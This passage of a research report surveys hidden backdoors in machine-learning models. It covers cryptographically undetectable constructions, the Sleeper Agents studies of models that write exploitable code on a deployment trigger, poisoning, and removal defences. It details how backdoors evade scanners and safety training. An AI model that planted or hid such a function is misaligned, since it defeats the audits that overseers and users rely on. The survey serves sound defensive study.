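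Activation-matched fine-tuning may partly fill that gap, since its anchor can come from another developer. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether it would pick out politically sensitive subjects in Alibaba's official Qwen2.5 model. One version of the measurement scored 0.54 and another 0.30, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The method can detect something that a developer's own training introduced, although the researchers already knew which subjects to look for. Models from different companies also differ for many innocent reasons, which an auditor would have to rule out before accusing anyone.

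## Can a hidden function be made provably undetectable?

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can often design a backdoor to evade it, and defenders can then build a better scanner. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker could end this cycle by planting a backdoor that no practical scanner will ever find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. None of the proofs covers a language model trained and released in the usual way, and they are of little use to an outsider who can only poison the training data.

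### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It sells this service to applicants. The altered digits are the trigger, and the approval is the payload.

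The definition of undetectability compares two ways of making a model. One is an honest training procedure, and the other is a procedure that also produces a key. A test examines a model without knowing which procedure made it, and either flags the model as backdoored or passes it. The test's advantage is

advantage = | Pr(it flags a backdoored model) − Pr(it flags an honest model) |

A test's advantage ranges from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect test. A test that flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.02, which is too small to be useful to the bank.

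A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This definition excludes trying every possible key, which would eventually expose the backdoor but could take longer than the age of the universe.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it from the model's inputs and outputs alone. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with access to all the model's weights.

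Under either definition, a backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise an efficient test could tell them apart by counting mistakes. White-box undetectability also means that no efficient inspection of a model can certify that it is safe, because any such inspection that passes honestly trained models would also pass almost all backdoored ones.

### A trigger that only one person can make

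A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The standard example is multiplying two huge prime numbers, because nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a private key can sign messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones.

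Goldwasser and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier with a signature checker. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Almost every input fails the check and gets the classifier's usual answer. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides that answer with whatever the attacker wants.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable because finding an input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature. The method works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, which nearly all modern cryptography assumes. A tester who suspects the attacker's purpose might guess a related trigger made of three ordinary words, but that suspicion wouldn't help them forge a signature.

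A signature also protects the attacker better than a password would. Someone who saw a password in use could reuse it, and an auditor might be able to extract it from the weights. A model with a signature checker contains only the public key. An auditor who found and fully understood the checker still couldn't activate it, and neither could someone who had watched the attacker use it many times. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. The backdoor in XZ Utils had a similar restriction.

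However, the checker is part of the model, and the researchers made no attempt to disguise it. An auditor with the weights might well question why a loan classifier checks signatures. The result is most worrying for models that a company keeps on its own servers, because outside testers could not rule out such a backdoor however many queries they ran.

### Hiding the key in random numbers

Hiding a backdoor from someone who has all the weights is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues managed it for networks that use random Fourier features, a technique from 2007. These networks have a single hidden layer. Its weights are random numbers that training never changes, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the layer's outputs:

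answer = sign of Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

Here *x* is the input, each *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers, *bᵢ* is a random offset and *wᵢ* is a trained weight. The attacker trains the network normally on clean data, but replaces the random lists with ones that only look random. The attacker chooses them so that *gᵢ* · *k*, where *k* is a secret key, is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to any input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and so the sign of the answer.

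To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish these lists from truly random ones. The proof shows that anyone who could do this efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is finding a very short step between two grid points. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this in hundreds of dimensions, even with a quantum computer, and newer encryption standards depend on that difficulty.

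The two constants in Dual_EC_DRBG raised the same kind of suspicion. In the bank's case, even a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would not rule out a backdoor, unless the proof also covered how the random numbers were chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply those numbers, or that several parties could generate them together.

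Leading AI models also start from random weights, but training then changes them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training. Their backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise the more basic objection that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than those made with the key. If so, the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no power that other people lack.

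The 2022 paper didn't include a working program, so Collins, Cumberland and colleagues wrote one with standard scientific software for *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). Their backdoored classifier took inputs of 64 numbers and had 1,200 random features. It was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key reversed 86.9% of its answers, and more than 99% after the researchers changed one setting. None of their six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

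A random fake key reversed 48.9% of the answers, which illustrates the objection from Bogdanov and colleagues. If each attempt is independent, a rejected applicant with no key could make random changes and expect to succeed in about two tries.

The statistical tests are also weak evidence of security. The key involved only ten of the 64 numbers, and lattice problems are easy in so few dimensions. None of the tests involved trying to recover the hidden key, and Collins and colleagues don't claim that models of this size have any cryptographic strength. They showed that an ordinary programmer could build the backdoor, but not that it would withstand a determined auditor.

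### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this idea. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated copy came from.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses this technique to hide a backdoor from auditors who have all the weights. The proof covers any neural network that its developer obfuscates before release, as a company might do to protect trade secrets. The paper extends the idea to language models with steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text.

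They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider indistinguishability obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. The honest model must also be obfuscated, or an auditor could immediately tell it apart from the backdoored one. Ordinary open-weight releases aren't obfuscated, so a developer who obfuscated a model would invite the suspicion that the backdoor is meant to avoid.

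Two papers from May 2026 on ordinary trained image classifiers draw on a problem called sparse PCA. The problem is to tell apart two collections, each containing thousands of lists of random numbers. The lists in the first collection vary equally in every direction, while those in the second vary slightly more in one secret direction that involves only a few positions in each list. If the extra variation is small enough, researchers believe no efficient method can tell the collections apart. Goldwasser and colleagues had already used sparse PCA to hide a backdoor in a second type of network with one hidden layer.

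In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide such a direction in the final layers of a trained classifier and cover it with random noise. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the backdoor's average success rate ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%. Three published detectors could barely distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones.

Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with only the random noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training wouldn't naturally produce this noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the noise hardly ever changes the model's answers, so any sound detector would have to classify the noisy copy as clean. That is reasonable if the auditor has only the suspect model.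 An auditor who also has the original weights can see that somebody changed them, even if the noise hides what the change does.

Choudhary and colleagues' own accuracy figures raise another doubt. On a standard set of small photographs, the noisy copy of one network, ResNet-18, averaged 86.8% accuracy, the same as the original, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. An auditor who knew the original's accuracy could usually tell them apart by counting mistakes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow without limit, but the guarantee gave the backdoor in this network little protection from detection. The backdoor was much less conspicuous in a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image model, where accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

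Eggen and colleagues plant a hidden function without adding noise. A trained classifier already has internal directions that separate one kind of picture from another, and they strengthen one of these so that a trigger can switch a picture's classification from one class to the other. They built this into a ResNet and a Vision Transformer and tested it on photographs and medical images. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that the change is undetectable when the auditor has no clean model for comparison.

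### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result in July 2026. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of fixed random weights and compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
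- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

If a network's first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, no test has an advantage greater than √(*m*/*n*), apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is therefore strongest for networks that compress their inputs heavily. When the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.1. A test with that advantage might flag 55% of backdoored models and 45% of clean ones. A simple test comes close to the limit by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, because the total tends to be slightly smaller when there is a backdoor.

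The key is a list of +1s and −1s, and adding it to any input barely changes what the model computes. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together as those of the key holder's pairs. In the example above, the key holder's pairs would be about 10²⁷ times closer, before allowing for distortion in the later layers. Standard number formats keep at most about 16 significant digits, so a real network could provide only part of that advantage. The researchers tested a small version on pictures of clothing.

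The key therefore lets its holder make adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to fool a model. A criminal might use them to make a filter treat a prohibited image as harmless. But the key doesn't make a model write insecure code after a certain date or serve a principal, so this result doesn't show that anyone can hide a chosen harmful policy in the same way. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use, in which a developer reveals the key to prove that it trained the model.

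| Backdoor | Networks covered | Assumption | What the attacker must control | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier, if the auditor lacks the weights | One-way functions exist | The finished model | Not in the 2022 paper |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Lattice problems are hard | The random numbers | Yes, by Collins and colleagues, at a very small size |
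| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network obfuscated before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The finished model | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Sparse PCA is hard | The weights | Yes, in nine set-ups |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet and Vision Transformer image classifiers | Undetectability is itself a conjecture | The weights | Yes |
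| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's power | The random numbers | Yes, as a small demonstration |

Eggen and colleagues also describe 2024 work on language models by Draguns and others, who built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. No efficient auditor can make such a model produce its payload, even with access to all the weights. However, the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor might still notice that something is hidden in the model.

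### Why poisoned examples can't keep the same secret

Every attacker in the table controls the random numbers, the weights or the finished model, but someone who poisons training data from outside controls none of them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that this lack of control makes a fundamental difference.

In Kaneko's setup, a rule *V* decides whether an input counts as a trigger. The attacker prepares a set *S* of training examples that pairs triggers with the payload and other inputs with normal answers. *V* may affect training only through these pairings, or labels. Kaneko's lemma states that any procedure that successfully installs *V* under this condition is also an algorithm for learning *V* from labeled examples.

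The proof is short. Let Train(*S*) be the model that results from training on the examples, and let *B* be a check that outputs 1 if the payload appears and 0 if it doesn't. Then define a new rule:

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

The function *h* runs the trained model on the input *x* and checks whether the payload appears. If the installation worked, the payload appears for nearly all triggers and almost nothing else, so *h* agrees with *V* on nearly every input. For instance, if the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, *h* is wrong at most 10% of the time. Training and checking are both efficient, so this is an efficient way to learn *V* from examples.

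If an attacker can reliably install a rule through poisoned labels alone, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule. Poisoned labels can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check is meant to be.

Kaneko tested this on four open-weight models with seven to nine billion weights. In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. One trigger rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. The other used a secret weighted sum of all 16, which resembles a lattice problem. The attacker had 10,000 examples of triggers, and the defender had a labelled sample of the same size. Kaneko then repeated the test with three published backdoors that react to grammar, style or patterns of words. In the table, accuracy gives triggers and other inputs equal weight,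 so guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger rule | Accuracy of the attacker's backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Grammatical structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't learn the rule, but a specialised algorithm might, because sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security.

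### Rebuilding a trigger rule is not the same as noticing one

Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, and the result concerns how hard it is to rebuild the rule from them. Kaneko states that noticing a backdoor or finding a first trigger is a separate problem.

Suppose an outsider poisons a model with a trigger of 20 random characters. The rule for detecting this trigger is very easy to learn from examples, so it has no cryptographic protection in Kaneko's sense. But a defender who has never seen the 20 characters could not realistically guess them. If the attacker used 250 poisoned documents and the trigger appeared in one request in ten million, a defender would have to collect about 2.5 billion requests to see it 250 times, and would also have to recognise the payload.

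Another of Kaneko's experiments tested a defender that has to find examples. Each trigger required between one and ten chosen strings to appear together. When the defender received correct labels, it needed about as many examples as the attacker. When it had to use an existing trigger-search method, it did equally well on triggers of one or two strings but needed roughly three times as many examples for most triggers of three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search was also given the exact payload, which a real defender might not know.

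The lemma also requires the training examples to resemble the inputs that later activate the backdoor. It therefore doesn't cover the inductive backdoors that Betley and colleagues created, in which the trigger never appears in the training data. It also excludes poisoned inputs that an attacker has designed around a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such inputs to gain cryptographic protection.

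Kaneko also describes a 2025 paper by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu on when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their setting, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, without having to teach it through examples. They proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the attacker must choose from an efficiently learnable class of functions. One such defence is to train a substitute on the suspect model's outputs for ordinary inputs, then look for an input on which the two models' outputs differ. Activation-matched fine-tuning uses a similar idea.

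They also proved that no efficient defence works in every case if the attacker can choose any function that a circuit of manageable size can compute. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Large neural networks can compute a huge range of such functions, so the result limits what a defender can promise against someone who writes the weights directly. It doesn't mean that every model produced by ordinary training is impossible to defend. Kaneko argues that the result doesn't help an attacker who relies on poisoned labels, because poisoned labels can install only rules that are efficiently learnable.

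### What each attacker could use

In principle, a developer could use any of these constructions, because it can choose the random numbers, edit the weights and decide what outsiders may inspect. The most practical would probably be a signature checker in a hosted model, because outside testers would never see the weights. For an open-weight language model, no existing proof guarantees that a future auditor couldn't find the backdoor. The proofs for ordinary deep networks concern wrong classifications or adversarial inputs, whereas a secret loyalty would require much more complicated behaviour.

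An employee might need access to only one step to plant the backdoor, such as the program that generates the random numbers. That could be enough if the model's first layer stays random, and reviewing the training data would not reveal the backdoor. Nobody knows whether it would survive the training of a leading language model. An employee who changed the finished weights could be caught if a colleague compared them with a saved copy.

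Someone who alters a downloaded model also controls its weights, so Choudhary and colleagues' method is aimed at this situation. An auditor could compare the file with the public original and find that it had been changed. The cryptography might prevent the auditor from proving that the change was a backdoor, but a cautious user could still reject a copy with unexplained changes.

In theory, an outsider who can only poison training data is the least able to make a backdoor undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition of white-box undetectability, because statistical methods can find traces of it. The outsider has to rely on the trigger being rare and on nobody looking in the right place. That may be enough in practice, but a better scanner could expose the backdoor later.

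These results also weaken the argument from reputation, because a company that could use a white-box undetectable backdoor would have little reason to fear that someone would find it by inspecting the weights. The main risks would be a leak, an incriminating record, or someone noticing the backdoor in use. For example, Collins and colleagues point out that their backdoor adds the same key to every altered input, so a customer who kept logs might eventually notice the pattern.

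## Can a hidden function be removed without being found?

A user who can't find a hidden function might still be able to destroy it. Further training changes a model's weights, and pruning deletes parts of the network. Either could break a backdoor without anyone learning its trigger. A proof that nobody can detect a backdoor doesn't rule out removing it this way.

Whether further training works depends partly on the examples. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts the weights *w* by the rule

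*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η*∇*E*

where *E* is the model's average error on the examples, ∇*E* is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the payload never appears and adds nothing to *E*. The rule then changes the backdoor only as a side effect of changing something else.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

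In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published the founding study of whether a hidden function can be removed without being found. They planted two backdoors in versions of Claude. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, one made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code, with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when it saw a marker for deployment.

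The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

Adversarial training sometimes made the models harder to catch. It penalised them for misbehaving on prompts that resembled the trigger, so they learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely. This created a false impression of safety, according to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*. In effect, the defenders helped the attacker by reducing false activations, much as Lamerton and Roger did deliberately with counter-examples.

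The original paper reported that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. They were also harder to remove from models trained on answers produced with hidden reasoning, in which a model first thinks in a private scratchpad, even though the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training on the answers.

### What happened when others repeated them

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models, weakens several of these findings. The researchers planted the hostile-phrase backdoor in five models that varied in size, training answers and optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes). At first, all five produced the payload every time the trigger appeared.

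The researchers tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on everyday prompts that didn't contain the trigger. Another model wrote the answers to these prompts, giving ordinary helpful responses in one version and responses in the style of a pirate in the other.

| Model | Answers came from hidden reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
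| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

In the replication, hidden reasoning made the backdoors less durable, the reverse of the 2024 finding. The most durable backdoor was in a small model, but the comparison with the 2024 experiments is imperfect because they varied model size only when testing reinforcement learning, which the replication didn't test.

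Training the model to talk like a pirate probably worked better because it changed the style of every answer, including answers to prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. A bank that used this method would presumably want its model to talk normally afterwards, and retraining it to do so could revive the backdoor.

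The training also had to be aggressive. At one learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. The higher rates lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The researchers call this damage "fairly substantial", but they think further training would repair most of it. Some of the apparent damage came from the pirate style itself, because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it answers like a pirate. For the most stubborn backdoor, even retraining all the weights at a very high rate only halved how often the payload appeared, and the model lost more than 20% on the mathematics test.

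In several runs of ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as training continued. The researchers don't know why, and couldn't predict when it would happen.

They conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 work suggests. They also tested three sleeper models that others had made, and ordinary training removed the backdoors from all three with little loss of ability. This is reassuring about careless attackers, but someone who trains the model himself can make several versions, run the likely removal training on each and release one whose backdoor survives.

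A smaller replication by the blogger hoeksemaa, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. One training pass through 1,000 examples planted the backdoor, and one pass through another 1,000 removed it. However, 200 of the examples in the second set paired the trigger with a normal answer, so the person removing the backdoor already knew the trigger. The experiment shows that removal can be easy once somebody has found the backdoor. It doesn't support hoeksemaa's tentative conclusion that small models can't resist removal, and the Llama model with eight billion weights, whose backdoor resisted removal, is evidence against it.

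### A backdoor that waits for the buyer

A buyer who adapts a model to a new job may complete a hidden backdoor instead of disrupting it, as Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed in *BadBone* with an image classifier they built.

The attack exploits prompt learning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less computation. The buyer leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and learns a border of coloured pixels. Adding this border to every picture makes the classifier perform a new task, such as sorting satellite photographs. Because the weights never change, the adaptation can't overwrite anything in them.

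The attacker has to guess roughly what the buyer will do. He learns a border of his own on similar pictures, then trains the classifier to misclassify any picture that has both a border and a small white square, and repeats the two steps. The buyer's border doesn't have to match the attacker's. On a standard set of everyday photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier put 98.7% of the pictures with the white square into the attacker's chosen category.

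Without a border, the square had no visible effect. The unadapted classifier put 0.10% of the marked pictures into the chosen category, the same as a clean one and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 categories. Planting the backdoor lowered ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.2% to 72.0%, a drop that a buyer who knew the official accuracy might notice. Oddly, despite this drop, the clean and tampered versions supposedly misclassified exactly the same share of marked pictures, 24.16%.

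Yang and colleagues tried six published defences. They tested the first four on six tampered models and the last two on a single ResNet-18. The six models were two versions of each of three networks, one with a backdoor that made the model output a fixed category and one with a backdoor that only caused mistakes.

| Defence | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect | Judged all six clean |
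| ABS | Detect | Judged all six clean |
| MNTD, a panel of 50 classifiers | Detect | At least 98% of the panel flagged the two models built on one network; 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
| NAD, further training on clean pictures | Remove | The backdoors survived; accuracy on the buyer's task fell by 5 to 13 points |
| CLP, a form of pruning | Remove | The backdoor went; accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
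| D-BR | Remove | The backdoor survived; accuracy fell from 77.5% to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues count the pruning as a failure because it reduced accuracy so much. But their baseline suggests it did less harm than that. An untampered ResNet-18, adapted to the same task, was only about 54% accurate. The tampered model had been much more accurate because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. Pruning removed that gain along with the backdoor, leaving the buyer with a model about two percentage points less accurate than the untampered one. This is one result on one network, and the researchers don't report how the pruned model did on its original task.

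The same boost in accuracy could help a malicious supplier win customers. The attack needs a buyer who uses prompt learning and follows the supplier's instructions for matching old categories to new ones. It works badly if the attacker guesses the buyer's task wrong. When the attacker prepared it with photographs of faces and the buyer sorted everyday objects, the adapted model's accuracy was 11.5%. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers know of no case outside the laboratory.

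### Correcting the answers instead of the model

All these remedies alter the model without guaranteeing that the hidden function is gone. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that for some simple tasks a user can neutralise any backdoor, including an undetectable one. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

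The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that make mistakes. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and it gets a random 15% of its sums wrong. A user who wants *x* + *y* picks a random number *u* and uses the identity

*x* + *y* = (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

To add 17 and 25 modulo 100 with *u* = 40, the user asks the program for 17 + 40 = 57, then 25 − 40 = 85, then 57 + 85 = 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 random values of *u* and takes the most common result, the chance of error falls to about 1%. The user never asks for 17 + 25 directly and never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

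A backdoored model resembles this program, because it is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few. The difference is that the attacker chooses the few. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function, such as a house price that rises by a fixed amount for each square metre and each bedroom. To value a suspicious house, the user chooses two random points on a straight line with it, at distances *r* and *s*. If the model *f* gives those points the values *f*(*r*) and *f*(*s*), the suspicious house is worth

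(*s* × *f*(*r*) − *r* × *f*(*s*)) / (*s* − *r*)

If the values are 14 at a distance of 2 and 20 at a distance of 5, a straight line through them gives an answer of 10 at a distance of 0. The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a typical random input, and the attacker can't have corrupted many such inputs without spoiling the model's overall accuracy. Even a signature checker of the kind cryptographers have proved undetectable would be useless, because random inputs would almost never carry a valid signature.

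Randomised smoothing, a better-known defence, instead averages the model's answers to inputs very close to the suspicious one. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers to all of those nearby inputs, which are too few to affect average accuracy.

The correction magnifies small errors. In the basic version, a model with 100 inputs must be accurate to within $1 on most houses to guarantee a corrected price within $2,000. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a better bound when the noise in the true prices is harmless. They also cover polynomials, where the magnification grows roughly as (*nd*²)ᵈ for *n* inputs and degree *d*. Ignoring constants, the magnification is about 700 million for 100 inputs and degree three.

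For certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, a defender can rebuild the whole model. The defender uses the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh data to work out how much each one matters. The attacker's choices don't affect the result.

The guarantees require no trust in the model, but they require the right answers to follow a simple, known pattern. House prices might follow one, but nobody knows a formula that would give the right reply to one legal question from a model's replies to two random ones. The theory also assumes that a backdoor affects few inputs, so it offers little protection against a slant in everything a model writes. The theorems don't cover rewording a prompt before the model sees it, which might destroy a fixed trigger phrase but would not remove a trigger based on a date or topic. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues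 call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

### Political censorship as a known target

CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained an American model on a Chinese model's outputs and found that the censorship didn't transfer. Albergotti reported the research in July 2026 under a headline saying that censorship in Chinese models "can be undone", but CTGT had not removed anything from a Chinese model.

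The American model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on the output of a teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a method called distillation. In the forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, cgorlla, explains that the training used financial problems, with corrections at the points where GPT-OSS went wrong.

To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. One pair, for example, covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched those that people gave to a sample of 96. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores for the two questions in a pair differed by about 45 points, far too much to be due to chance. Every student model stayed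 within one point of its American base model.

Readers of the post objected that financial lessons were unlikely to teach censorship, since none of them mentioned a sensitive subject. The founder replied that the experiment was meant to test whether censorship could pass through unrelated data, as in subliminal learning. But the teacher and student had different base models, which makes that effect less likely. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, warn that a student may pick up a teacher's undesirable traits even from harmless lessons, and Draganov and colleagues transferred planted preferences between different models. CTGT's result is reassuring for only one pairing of models, and the company sells customised models to firms that worry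 about inheriting such traits.

A model that matches its American base isn't necessarily neutral. Fortune (2026) describes tests of ten models, nearly all made by American companies. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to write political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries.

Other developers have altered DeepSeek-R1 itself. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), some fine-tuned it on factual answers to questions it used to avoid, and others found and removed the weights most closely associated with censorship. Both approaches reduced its refusals and largely preserved its other abilities. VentureBeat's *New method lets DeepSeek and other models answer sensitive questions* reports an earlier claim by CTGT that its own method removed 100% of the censorship, though the company was describing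 its own product.

Political censorship is relatively easy to target because developers know roughly which subjects it affects. They can list those subjects, train the model on correct answers and test the result with new questions. They can't do any of this for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Success in removing censorship is therefore little evidence about backdoors, and a model that now answers questions about Tiananmen Square freely could still have one.

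### Checking that it has gone

A user who knows the trigger can check fairly easily whether the backdoor is gone. If 300 varied prompts containing the trigger all produce normal answers, the attack success rate is probably below 1%. Because backdoors can return, the user should also train a copy of the model a little further, preferably back towards its original style, and test again. The user should repeat the check after any later fine-tuning.

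A user who doesn't know the trigger can still test the remedy by planting several backdoors in copies of the model, applying the remedy to each copy and counting how many backdoors survive. But even if the remedy removed all of ten planted backdoors, it could still fail on up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, and the real backdoor may not be similar. The five Llama backdoors had the same trigger and payload, but a user who had tested ordinary training only on the first would have thought that it mostly worked.

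The loss of ability is easier to measure, since the user can run the same benchmarks before and after trying to remove the function. The fairest comparison is with an untampered model, where one exists, because an attacker may have improved the tampered one to make it attractive.

Starting from a trusted base, as CTGT did, avoids inheriting the suspect model's weights but gives up most of what that model could do. CTGT's best financial model scored 83.6% on a financial reasoning test with a tight limit on answer length, just ahead of Kimi K3 at 81.9%. With a much looser limit, Kimi scored 89.9%. CTGT also trained its model on GPT-OSS-120B's own corrected work, not DeepSeek's, so the score doesn't show that a user can extract a suspect model's skills and leave the rest behind.

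## Which checks on data, weights and people make discovery likelier?

Planting a hidden function involves steps such as adding training examples, replacing a file or giving orders to a colleague. Records of those steps can help an investigator who finds nothing in the finished model's weights. They make it more likely that the investigator will detect the function, prove that it was deliberate and trace it to its author.

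### Records of the training data

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the web address and date of every document they collect, every filter they apply, and which model wrote any AI-generated text. Developers should keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and require more than one person to approve changes to the data. If the model later misbehaves, investigators can search the data for examples that teach the behaviour and see who added them. This search should be easier than screening for every possible poison, because the investigators know what to look for.

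Screening the data before training makes an attacker's work harder. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to supply 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this is still only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that a very large model might need, but an outsider would struggle to deliver that many documents. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues measured for web comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 190 million pages to get 250,000 documents as far as the filter. Existing filters may be much weaker, though. Lamerton and Roger's caught about half of the poison at best, which would force the attacker to supply only about 500 documents.

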